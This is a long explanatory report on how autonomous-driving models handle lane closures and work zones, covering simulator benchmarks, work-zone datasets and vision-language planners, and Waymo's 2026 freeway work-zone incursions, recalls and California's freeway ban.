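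Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models don't reason directly about drivable space. The evidence supports this for steering round obstacles in CARLA, but not as a general claim. The models often braked correctly for animals they had never seen, especially tall ones with legs like a person's, which suggests they had learned something broader than a fixed list of objects. They also had difficulty steering round obstacles on familiar routes, so some of the failures occurred because the models had never mastered a hard manoeuvre.

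The rule-based program's harmonic mean of 94.6 shows that a car can drive the altered routes. It doesn't show that hand-written rules are better than learning, because the people who designed the test had extended the program's rules to cover the new scenarios, while the learned models were not allowed to practise them. PlanT 2.0 also received true object positions and scored only 64.8. Much of the gap between the two programs therefore comes from how they respond to the scenarios rather than how well they detect objects.

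### Later entries

Newer systems have done much better. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a success rate of 85.0% for BridgeDrive, a model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. This figure averages the familiar and altered routes, so even if BridgeDrive succeeded on every familiar route, it must have succeeded on at least 70% of the altered ones, more than any of the seven models in the original study.

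ROSE-Drive is a layer of software around an existing driving model. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds programmed skills that can take over part of the driving. The skill for obstacles measures how far an obstruction extends and where the free road ends, a calculation the models seemed to lack. It then plans a path round the obstruction and back into the lane, timed to fit the traffic. A small vision-language model suggests when the car needs a skill. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the software continues it until the car is back in its lane, even if the vision-language model no longer suggests it. In a merge, the driving model can steer while a skill controls the speed.

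The table gives success rates on all 200 routes. The middle column is for a version that Huang and colleagues froze before using Fail2Drive to improve it.

| Driving model | Alone | With ROSE-Drive, before revision on Fail2Drive | With ROSE-Drive, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |

For the last column, AI coding agents examined records of drives on Fail2Drive's routes and rewrote the skills and the rules for combining them. The model weights stayed the same, but the system had been improved using the same routes it was tested on, which is the weakness Fail2Drive was meant to remove. The middle column is better evidence of an ability to handle new situations, and its gains of 18 and 13 points are still large. SimLingo's gain comes partly from the lidar data that ROSE-Drive gave it, which it lacks on its own.

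Even with the programmed skills, the system relied on its learned model, AutoMoT. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, some chosen because AutoMoT drove them badly, AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39, and AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive succeeded on 60. When Huang and colleagues replaced AutoMoT with a rule-based planner and kept everything else the same, the system succeeded on only 27.

Small differences between entries can be misleading because research groups can add their own rules. *AutoAgent0* (2026), another system that checks a driving model's plans and proposes alternatives, stops each route after 180 seconds of simulated time to reduce computation. It counts a car still waiting at that point as a failure and multiplies the car's driving score by 0.7.

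### From the simulator to the road

Passing one obstacle on a short route is much easier than driving for an hour without a mistake. If a model passes 90% of single obstacles and its failures are independent, it will pass ten in a row only 35% of the time. Huang and colleagues also tested AutoMoT on the 36 longer routes of Longest6, where its driving score was 25, compared with 84 to 90 on the two versions of Bench2Drive. ROSE-Drive raised the Longest6 score to 52, which still leaves many infractions or unfinished routes.

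The traffic is also artificial. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise CARLA benchmarks for relying on other vehicles whose setup and behaviour are specified by hand. They rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and filled them with traffic from 800 real recordings. However, the recorded vehicles do not react to the test car, so the method is unsuitable for testing merges. Neither hand-specified nor recorded traffic reproduces a dense queue of human drivers at a taper.

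Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and they don't claim that their results carry over to real roads. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. This argument is reasonable for models trained in CARLA. But a model trained on real camera images might fail in the simulator only because the simulated images differ from its training data, and still handle real cones well.

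All the tested models are research systems. A commercial fleet records thousands of differently arranged work zones, so its software is unlikely to depend on one sign the way TransFuser++ did. It could still learn to rely on a subtler cue that its recordings share, such as the advance signs at nearly every freeway closure. A company can check for this with Fail2Drive's method by simulating a closure its cars already handle and removing the signs, then the arrow board, then every second cone.

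## Since 2024: data sets and models made for work zones

The models in these simulator tests had trained on one standard construction site, so they may have failed only because they needed more examples. Since 2024, several groups have collected and labelled many examples of real closures and trained models on them. This training has greatly improved how well models recognise cones and signs, but has improved their choice of path less.

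### ROADWork

A team at Carnegie Mellon built a public collection of images from about 5,000 work zones, described in *ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Earlier driving data included few work zones. nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, has only 19 sequences with work zones, according to *Supplemental Material for ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

The team first collected 2,338 images by driving around Pittsburgh with smartphones mounted in the car, and used them to train initial models. An automatic search of 45 million frames from another source then produced nearly 100,000 candidates, from which people chose 5,078, about one frame in 9,000. Such a search tends to find sites that resemble the ones already collected, so it may miss the most unusual closures. The remaining 2,234 images came from existing data sets, drives at night and in bad weather,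 and a commuter bus that covered the same route for two years.

Annotators outlined 15 types of object, including cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards. They also recorded the state of each arrow board, transcribed the signs (360 different texts in all) and wrote a description of each scene. For 129,017 video frames, software calculated the path the car had driven and drew it on the image.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested general-purpose models that can search an image for any object named in words. They scored each model by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the model finds more objects, outlines them better and makes fewer false detections.

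| Model | Trained on ROADWork | AP, all objects | AP, small in the image | AP, large in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | No | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Detic | No | 4.2 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | Yes | 29.9 | 16.0 | 43.8 |
| Mask DINO | Yes | 36.4 | 20.2 | 52.2 |
| Mask DINO, extra video frames | Yes | 39.0 | 22.1 | 55.0 |

After training on these images, Mask R-CNN, a 2017 design, scored seven times as high as the better general-purpose model. Vocabulary may explain part of the gap, since a model can detect an object but lack the road crews' term for it, such as "tubular marker". Even the best detector did much worse on objects that look small, such as cones and signs seen from the distance at which a car on a freeway has to decide to merge.

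Signs were also hardest to read at a distance. A standard text reader got 56% of the words right across all signs but only 13% on small ones. When the team used its trained detector to find each sign, then cropped and enlarged it, accuracy rose to 60.5% across all signs and 34.5% on small ones.

Work-zone equipment also looks different from city to city. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points as the team added labelled images from more cities. A detector trained on labelled images from only one city and unlabelled images from the others scored 5.4 points lower on cones and 20.7 points lower on vertical panels than one trained on labels from every city. A company that expands to a new city may therefore have to label images of closures there too.

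For path prediction, the team trained two versions of a network on the same recorded paths. The version that had also learned to recognise work-zone objects placed 75.3% of its paths within half a degree of the recorded one, as seen from the camera, compared with 67.2% for the other. Half a degree is about 2.6 feet at 300 feet. The gain is useful, but the test was fairly easy because the network received the first quarter of the path's points as input.

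It still failed at heavily blocked sites and sometimes aimed for the vehicle ahead. In one sequence, its path led into work-zone objects, and it corrected the path only when the car was close to them. At freeway speed, such a late correction could leave no time to merge.

### Vision-language models in work zones

Carmakers including Li Auto and Geely have started building vision-language models into their driving systems, partly because these models can apply general knowledge to unfamiliar scenes. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used ROADWork to test how well such models plan a path. One reason for concern was a crash in China earlier that year, in which a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance failed to slow for a highway construction site and three people died.

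Liao and colleagues tested three general models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL) and three built for driving (DriveLM, RoboTron-Drive and SimLingo). According to their abstract, mainstream models failed to produce a correct path in 68.0% of cases. They counted a path as wrong if it was more than 50 pixels from the recorded path on average and its end point was more than 100 pixels off. They also counted a whole scenario as failed if more than half its cases failed. The scenario failure rate ranged from 70% for GPT-4o to 82% for SimLingo.

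The errors are in pixels because ROADWork has no accurate depth data. This makes the 68% figure hard to interpret, since 50 pixels cover a few feet of road near the car and far more in the distance. Qwen's end points were also off by an average of 106 pixels on ordinary nuScenes drives, which is over the limit, so some of the failures probably reflect a general difficulty with precise coordinates. Qwen's average error of 286 pixels in work zones is better evidence that these scenes are harder, although the two data sets use different cameras. SimLingo learned to drive on simulated images, which may explain some of its errors on real ones.

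To find common causes, Liao and colleagues took the images on which every model failed and turned each into a diagram of the objects and their positions relative to the car. A program sorted the diagrams into ten groups, and people merged these into eight patterns. The table compares the average of the six models with REACT-Drive, Liao and colleagues' proposed remedy. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that hit something.

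| Pattern | End-point error, six models (pixels) | End-point error, REACT-Drive | Collision rate, six models | Collision rate, REACT-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cones or drums on the sidewalk | 318 | 122 | 14% | 0% |
| Dead-end road | 550 | 110 | 8% | 2% |
| Large work vehicles | 238 | 118 | 12% | 0% |
| Borrowing another lane to pass | 326 | 38 | 12% | 17% |
| Lane shift | 392 | 146 | 6% | 3% |
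| Overreaction to signs | 308 | 83 | 6% | 0% |
| Speeding up at the exit | 329 | 69 | 7% | 0% |
| Turning through the work zone | 514 | 127 | 8% | 12% |

Most of these patterns describe the kind of place where a model fails, but not the cause. For example, a model may fail at a lane shift because it doesn't detect the cones, or because it detects them and still follows the old lane lines.

REACT-Drive turns past failures into explicit rules. For each failure, a vision-language model receives the image and the correct path, then fills in a form with rules such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane. It then writes a short program that blocks off part of the road and picks a destination. If the destination is off the road or too far from the recorded one, the model gets the error and tries again. On the road, the system would look up the most similar stored case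 and run its program. The vision-language model would plan only when no similar case is stored.

Liao and colleagues report that REACT-Drive cut the average path error about threefold with Qwen, but their tables are inconsistent. One lists REACT-Drive's error with Qwen as 54.73 pixels, while another lists that figure for GPT-4o and 86.46 pixels for Qwen. Qwen alone averaged about 146 pixels over the eight patterns, so the improvement was either 2.7-fold or 1.7-fold. The collision rate rose when the car had to borrow a lane, the pattern most like driving round a closure. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a correct path sometimes has to pass close to the cones.

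Ordinary fine-tuning on ROADWork made Qwen less accurate. Its end points were off by 384 pixels, compared with 286 before. This was a single attempt with a lightweight method, so it doesn't rule out fine-tuning, but it does show that the same images can make a detector much better without improving a planner. The fine-tuned model also took 17.9 seconds per scene, in which a car at 65 mph covers over 1,700 feet. REACT-Drive took 0.58 seconds, or 55 feet.

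The stored rules carried over only partly to new situations. REACT-Drive's end-point error on turns through a work zone was 127 pixels when its store included such cases and 275 pixels when they were all left out. On 100 new images from 15 local work zones, its error was 106 pixels, less than half that of GPT-4o, the best of the other models tested on those images. The abstract describes this as an experiment with a real vehicle, but the vehicle only collected images, and the system did not drive it.

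### How Waymo's raters score a path

All these results depend on treating the recorded path as the only right answer. Waymo researchers tried to avoid this in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a data set of 4,021 short recordings of rare situations.

An automatic filter searched 6.39 million miles of driving and flagged 6,888 miles as possibly rare and difficult. Reviewers kept about 30% of what it flagged, which is 0.03% of all miles, or about one mile in 3,000. In the earlier invented example of rare cases in training, closures alone made up 0.05%.

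Construction is one of 11 categories, the largest of which are intersections, debris on the road and pedestrians. Counting only the construction category would understate how much of the data is relevant to lane closures, because some relevant situations fall under other categories. For instance, freeway merges count as multi-lane manoeuvres, and an emergency vehicle blocking the road at a crash or construction site counts as a special vehicle.

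For each recording in the validation and test sets, raters found the moment when the car first had to respond. A program generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds and reduced them to about a dozen. The raters chose three, at least one of them good, and scored each out of 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving.

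A model's planned path is then compared with the three rated ones. Near a path with rating s, it scores

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, sideways or lengthwise, whichever ratio is larger. At 25 mph and above, the permitted sideways distance is 1 metre after 3 seconds and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. The lengthwise limits are four times as large. The model's score is the average of the best of its three scores at 3 seconds and the best of its three at 5 seconds, with a minimum of 4.

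Suppose a lane is about to close, and the recorded driver moves into the open lane within 3 seconds. The raters gave this path a score of 10. They gave a 9 to a path that stays in the closing lane for the full 5 seconds, with enough road left to merge. The lanes are 3.7 metres apart. One model plans the later merge, and another plans a path midway between these two, straddling the lane line.

| Planned path | Distance from the recorded path | Rater-based score |
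|---|---|---|
| Later merge | 3.7 m | 9 |
| Straddling the line | 1.85 m | 5.4 |

Straddling the line looks twice as good as a valid merge when measured by distance. The rater-based score correctly ranks the merge higher, but it is still lenient. At 5 seconds alone, the straddling path would score 9.4, because the permitted distance has grown to half a lane. Beside a row of cones, an error that large can make the car hit them.

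Xu and colleagues found the same conflict in real entries to Waymo's public contest. Across 19 entries, the distance measure and the raters' scores were only mildly linked. WayNet was among the best on distance but scored below most of the others with the raters.

In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, training on the rare recordings raised a simple model's rater-based score slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and having the model generate several paths brought it to 7.39. The small gain from training is not surprising, since the training set had only about 11 hours of driving. These scores average over all the categories, so a model could improve on pedestrians while getting no better at construction sites.

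### WZPlanner: training on simulated closures

A simulator can supply far more labelled closures than anyone can film. Sahu and colleagues combined 149,478 frames from the CARLA simulator with 5,178 real frames from WorkZone3D. WorkZone3D has 21,650 samples with camera and lidar data from day, night, rain and snow, but it labels only three types of work-zone object and no paths. The team added lane edges, work-zone edges and paths to the real frames they used.

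To make the simulated frames, an operator placed cones, barrels or barriers on a virtual road and drove through the site once. Software then replayed the scene with different objects, light and rain. There are therefore far fewer different closures than frames.

Their latest network, BoundaryFormer++, simultaneously predicts lane edges, work-zone edges and up to two possible paths. The idea is that a network that has to draw the edge of a closure must learn what marks it. The method is far from ready for freeway closures because the predicted curves reach only 100 metres (328 feet) ahead, about half the stopping distance at 65 mph, and the car's target speed in the driving tests was at most 20 mph.

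The closed-loop results cover the 211 routes for which all four systems had valid runs when Sahu and colleagues froze the comparison.

| System | Driving score | Route completed | Routes without a fault | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundaryFormer++, camera and lidar | 64.4 | 87.0% | 34.3% | 47 |
| BoundaryFormer++, camera | 63.0 | 87.3% | 31.3% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 74.0% | 37.4% | 71 |
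| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 50.2% | 1.5% | about 244 |

SimLingo and TransFuser++ ran with their published weights and no extra training on these work zones, while BoundaryFormer++ had trained on more than 125,000 work-zone frames. The comparison therefore tests the training data as much as the design. BoundaryFormer++ also had an advantage because both its versions, including the "camera" one, used a separate lidar and a hand-written rule that slowed the car for anything solid in its path. This rule may account for some of the difference in collisions.

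Even with these advantages, the lead over SimLingo could be due to chance. When Sahu and colleagues resampled the road layouts, the lidar version was ahead by 5 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 points behind to 13 ahead. SimLingo also finished more routes without a fault. On 85 routes that mainly required a lane change or merge, SimLingo did so 34 times, compared with 17 for the lidar version. BoundaryFormer++ did better on routes where the car had to leave its lane, pass the site and return.

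Its accuracy fell sharply in towns it had not trained in. A predicted curve counted as correct if it was within half a metre of the true one on average. Accuracy was measured with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false curves. For the camera version, the score for work-zone edges fell from 0.72 in towns it had trained in to 0.17 in new ones, and the score for paths fell from 0.97 to 0.40. Adding lidar made little difference.

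Part of the problem was low confidence. In the hardest town, lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a curve from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the work-zone score from 0.08 to 0.36, though the curves stayed the same. The network had often drawn the edge of the closure in roughly the right place, but with too little confidence to report it. A developer could lower the threshold everywhere, but this would produce more false edges on open roads.

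Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on real images from three recorded drives and tested it on a fourth, recorded at night. The camera version scored 0.99 for paths but only 0.51 for work-zone edges, and adding lidar raised the edge score to 0.55. The network probably doesn't need the edges to find the path, since it nearly always found the path while misplacing many edges. Another possibility is that the drives had easy paths, as Sahu and colleagues suggest of their real data in an earlier experiment. The experiment used only four drives and no car followed the planned paths, so it is weak evidence of how the network would handle a difficult closure.

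### Generated scenes and models that reason in words

CARLA's users have to build each closure by hand, a limit that generative models may remove. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data, including for events its cars have rarely or never encountered. Waymo presents it as a way to prepare its system for such events.

Realistic scenes alone don't establish that claim. A useful test would train two copies of a driving model, one with generated closures and one without, and compare them at real closures that neither had met. The results from WZPlanner suggest one possible problem, as the network did very well on new frames from familiar towns but poorly elsewhere. A generator that has learned mostly from ordinary roads might also produce closures that look right but break the conventions, for example with cones that lead into the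 work area, and training on those could harm the driving model.

Another approach is to have the model reason in words before it plans. Nvidia released Alpamayo, an open model of this kind, in January 2026 and promotes it for rare and complicated situations. Generating text such as "the cones close my lane, so I must merge left" is meant to help the model make that merge, even at an unfamiliar site.

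The entries to Waymo's contest roughly test the general idea, though not Alpamayo itself. Xu and colleagues list three models that reason in words, with rater-based scores of 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99. Two models that produce paths without such reasoning scored 7.72 and 7.78, and a small network that used only three front cameras scored 7.54. The best entry reasoned in words, but reasoning gave no consistent advantage. The best entry had also trained with the rater-based score as its reward, while the weakest of the three reasoning models had trained to reduce distance from the recorded path. This difference in training could explain much of the gap between those two models.

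Written reasons can also be wrong, and explaining a plan clearly doesn't make it safer if it is based on cones that aren't there. When Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to describe work zones, it identified more of the objects present but also mentioned some that didn't exist. Giving it the output of their trained detector reduced these errors.

### More data or explicit rules

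The public experiments used too little data to refute the argument for scale. ROADWork has fewer than 10,000 labelled images, yet training on them greatly improved an old detector, and accuracy kept rising as images from more cities were added. A large fleet can supply far more training data. If 0.03% of the 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study were rare and difficult, that would be about 134 hours, or about 12 times the training part of Waymo's public data set. The study also found that driving in simulation improved steadily with more computing power.

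Supporters of scale can also argue that nobody can write rules for every closure. Crews improvise, workers wave cars through gaps, and a lane closed in the morning may be the only one open by afternoon. A rule against crossing a line of cones will strand the car when a worker directs it across one. A model trained on thousands of closures can learn such exceptions without anyone listing them.

The argument for rules is that a closure is itself a rule. A line of cones across a lane means "do not enter", even at the first closure a car meets. A programmer can write that down directly, whereas a network has to infer it from examples that barely affect its average error. Engineers can also test a rule at thousands of simulated closures and correct it after a failure without retraining the model. Waymo's experience is a problem for the argument for learning from data, since the company has far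 more data than any of these research groups and still had to recall its cars over freeway work zones in 2026.

Rules have also had some success in the experiments. REACT-Drive's stored rules reduced path errors where fine-tuning increased them, and ROSE-Drive's programmed skills raised success rates on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar obstacles. But neither system relies on rules alone.

A rule about cones still depends on detecting them. Detection of work-zone edges in unfamiliar towns scored 0.17, so a car that never crossed a detected edge would drive through many real ones and stop for some that don't exist. Better detection needs more labelled closures from more places. Once the cones are detected, more images of them may not help. PlanT 2.0 often failed in Fail2Drive even though it had every object's exact position. More varied examples or a rule could address that, but the rule would be easier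 to check before the car reached a real work crew.

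## November 2025 to December 2026: Waymo's freeway incursions, two recalls and California's ban

Waymo's driverless taxis began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Within about six months, at least 13 of the cars had driven into freeway work zones. Waymo recalled the software, updated every car and went back to the freeways. In the autumn its cars entered closed lanes again, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

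### Phoenix and the Bay Area, April and May 2026

Waymo's recall report to the federal regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the fullest account of the first incursions. On April 11, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway work zone. Five more cars did so on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. Waymo did not say which cities the restriction covered or when it ended.

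On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing the lane next to theirs and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The usual problem at a taper is that the car's own lane ends and it has to merge. Here, on the plainest reading of the report, the cars left an open lane for a closed one, and they would have passed the site if they had stayed in their lane.

The committee met on May 19 and restricted freeway driving again. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) lists San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami as the cities that lost freeway rides. On June 8 Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that had the company's fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a human. The count of thirteen incursions is a minimum, because the committee also considered "other events" that Waymo did not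 describe.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride from San Mateo to San Francisco that month. He recalled that the car sped up as the lanes were merging, with construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased it through the work zone until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade was frightened and sitting in the back seat, and it is unclear whether his car was one of the seven. But his account agrees with the recall report that the cars kept driving fast once inside the work zones.

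*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that at the time of the recall, NHTSA's crash data included four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix-area freeways, none of them in a work zone. The data therefore omitted the six Phoenix incursions, presumably because the cars had hit nothing and Waymo did not have to report them.

### Two explanations joined by "and/or"

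Waymo attributed the defect to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. For Phoenix, the report mentions only a failure to recognise the ramp-closure signs. For the Bay Area, it gives both explanations without linking either to a particular car.

The two faults are hard to separate because a planner has to weigh them against each other. Suppose a car comes up behind slowing traffic, with a row of cones beside it and an empty lane beyond the cones. It can brake or move into the empty lane. In this invented example, braking costs 5, which stands for discomfort and the chance that someone hits the car from behind. Driving in a closed lane costs 100, but the software isn't certain that the lane is closed, so it multiplies 100 by p, the chance it assigns to that. It enters the lane if

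100 × p < 5

which is true whenever p is below 5%. If the software puts the chance at 3%, entering costs 3 and the car goes in. If it puts the chance at 30%, entering costs 30 and the car brakes. The table changes the numbers one at a time.

| Cost of braking | Cost of driving in a closed lane | Believed chance that the lane is closed | Expected cost of entering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
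| 5 | 100 | 3% | 3 | Enters |
| 5 | 100 | 30% | 30 | Brakes |
| 40 | 100 | 30% | 30 | Enters |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | Brakes |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Brakes |

In the first row, the software has nearly missed the closure. In the third, it has half recognised the closure, but a truck close behind makes braking look so risky that the car goes in anyway. The two incursions look the same from outside. The fourth row shows that a heavier penalty for closed lanes can make up for poor recognition. In the last row, that penalty makes the car brake needlessly in fast traffic if the lane is open and the 1% comes from one stray cone.

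A programmer could replace this weighing with a flat ban on crossing a row of cones. The ban would still depend on detecting the row, and it could be wrong in an emergency, such as when a truck is about to hit the car from behind and an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go. Whether a car gave another hazard too much weight is therefore a matter of degree, and judging it requires the car's record of what it detected and how it scored its options. Waymo has those records but has not published them, and nobody outside the company can tell whether its planner uses explicit costs like the ones above.

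The defect also includes how the cars behaved after entering. A car that has not recognised the closure is unlikely to slow down, since the lane ahead may be empty for hundreds of feet. It may even treat the cones now on its other side as the edge of its lane and follow them further into the site.

Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank on NHTSA's form. It did so in the first version, which NHTSA dates June 17, and again in the amended version of July 2, after the company had finished the update. No published evidence therefore traces the fault to training data. Possible causes include too few closures in the training set, a detection threshold set too high, badly chosen weights in the planner, and a map that outweighed the sensors. The experiments in earlier sections make the first explanation plausible, but they tested other systems.

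### The June remedy

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. The July version of the report describes four changes to the software and two to the company's operations.

The first change improves recognition of freeway work zones. In the cost example, this raises the probability the software assigns to a closed lane being closed from 3% towards 30% or more. Waymo did not say how many closures the software recognised before and after the change, or from what distance.

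The second gives work zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. This addresses the case in the table's third row, where the car suspects a closure and enters anyway. The change probably causes more braking on open roads, but Waymo didn't report whether braking had increased.

The third makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone. This makes an incursion less dangerous, though it can't prevent one. By FHWA's stopping distances, a car traveling at 40 mph can stop for a worker who steps out 400 feet ahead, but a car traveling at 65 mph can't.

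The fourth change improves the response to emergency vehicles, again when the car detects that it may be in a work zone. Both this change and the speed reduction depend on the same recognition that had failed before. They may still help, because the software could slow down on weaker evidence than it needs to rule out a lane. But neither will help a car that mistakes a closed lane for an ordinary one.

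The first operational change identifies planned work zones and reduces the chance that a car enters one. It is the change best suited to the Phoenix incursions, which all involved planned closures. If Waymo knows that a ramp will close at 9 pm, it can route cars away from the ramp without relying on a camera to read the sign. However, closure records can be out of date, as described in the section on closure data. Waymo did not name the source of its closure information.

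The last change lets remote assistance staff do more when a car has entered a freeway work zone. A car at 65 mph covers 95 feet a second, so if staff need 10 seconds to notice the problem and respond, it travels 950 feet in that time. Their help can shorten an incursion but is unlikely to prevent one. A car can ask for advice when it is uncertain, but it won't ask if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, so someone has to notice the mistake.

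### Back on the freeways

Waymo's report gives June 25 as the date it began to resume freeway operations, but Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) puts the cars' return on July 29, starting in Phoenix. Both dates can be right, because freeway operations need not include public rides. Waymo may have driven the cars without passengers or with its own employees during the nearly five weeks in between, though neither source describes what the cars did. June 25 is the better starting date for counting the new software's freeway miles, and July 29 is better for counting how long the public rode on freeways with that software.

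The public return was gradual, and passengers had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval. Waymo told Engadget that even then it might send cars by another route for reasons it knew in advance, such as heavy traffic. The company had tested the update in simulation and planned to watch the return closely. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. In September Waymo added freeway rides in Austin.

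### Eleven more closed lanes

Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The dates do not quite agree. California's order cites three cars that entered an active closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates the incident to November 5, based on a statement from the state's DMV. If so, there were two groups of three, and the Burlingame cars were among the first eight. Otherwise, they may be the three of November 9. The total is 11 either way.

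Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes, number 26E086, on November 19. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. The first recall covered only fifth-generation cars. Waymo may have included the newer system because the two share software, so its inclusion doesn't prove that any sixth-generation car entered a closed lane. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and was still working on a remedy. Meanwhile, the cars stayed off freeways. Rivers reported on November 30 that the remedy was unfinished.

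Every car had received the June update, so the update did not eliminate the fault, though it may have reduced it. The filings list 13 incursions in roughly six months before the first recall and 11 in about four and a half months after June 25. But the freeway mileage for each period is not public, and the service was growing, so incursions per mile could have halved or doubled.

Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That is fair, since a company should file a recall when it finds a defect. However, a recall counts as complete once every car has the new software, which is little evidence that the software works. NHTSA was already asking whether another Waymo update worked, because most of the cars' recorded violations around stopped school buses happened after Waymo reported installing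 it.

### A police traffic break and an officer's hand signal

On November 6, a driverless Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco approached a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol cars were holding traffic back so a crew could clear debris. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes video of the car speeding past stopped traffic and trying to get around the patrol cars. It stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their vehicles. Rivers adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder.

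A traffic break has no cones, signs or map entry, and the road ahead of the patrol cars is deliberately kept empty, so a planner that looks for free space will find plenty there. To stay back, the planner has to treat a slow-moving patrol car as an order to all traffic behind it, including cars in lanes the patrol car isn't occupying at that moment.

The June remedy may not have applied here. Waymo said its improved response to emergency vehicles works when the car detects that it may be in a work zone, but this was an ordinary stretch of freeway until the police slowed the traffic. If the software has that condition, it could have worked as designed and still failed to respond to the patrol cars. Waymo has not published an explanation of this incident.

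A second recall filed on November 19, number 26E087, concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, at an intersection on May 8. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6.

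This car had recognised the officer's instruction and obeyed it, but it stopped obeying when it could no longer see the officer. Software for closures also has to remember what it has seen, because a lane is still closed when a truck hides its cones for several seconds. An instruction can't remain in force for ever, though, because an officer may leave without waving the car on, and a car that keeps waiting will block the intersection. The designer has to decide how long an unseen instruction lasts and what evidence cancels it, much as the team behind Boss had to decide how long its car should avoid a blocked road.

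### California's order

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11. The order applies to both the commercial service and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). No Waymo car may drive on a California freeway without a human driver. The order became public only on November 17, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it.

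The department can do this because Waymo needs its permits to operate in the state. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on April 28 that expanded the department's powers. Freedom Bunker reports that the rules let the department impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety. They also let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. A targeted restriction suits this case because the department could stop the freeway driving without stopping service on city streets. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets across its markets.

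The order has no end date. Waymo must show that it has taken "effective corrective actions to address the deficiencies", according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It must also provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department will then review the changes and decide whether driverless freeway driving can resume. The public statements set no number of miles, closures or tests, so the department can largely decide what proof is sufficient.

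California's order applies only in California. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in other states, also on November 11, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Resuming rides in Phoenix, Miami or Austin therefore depends on Waymo and on the remedy for the federal recall, while resuming them in California also requires the DMV's agreement.

### No collisions, or an imminent hazard

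Waymo stressed that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it reported none for any of the 11 events in the November recall. But the department called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. Its spokesman said these came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

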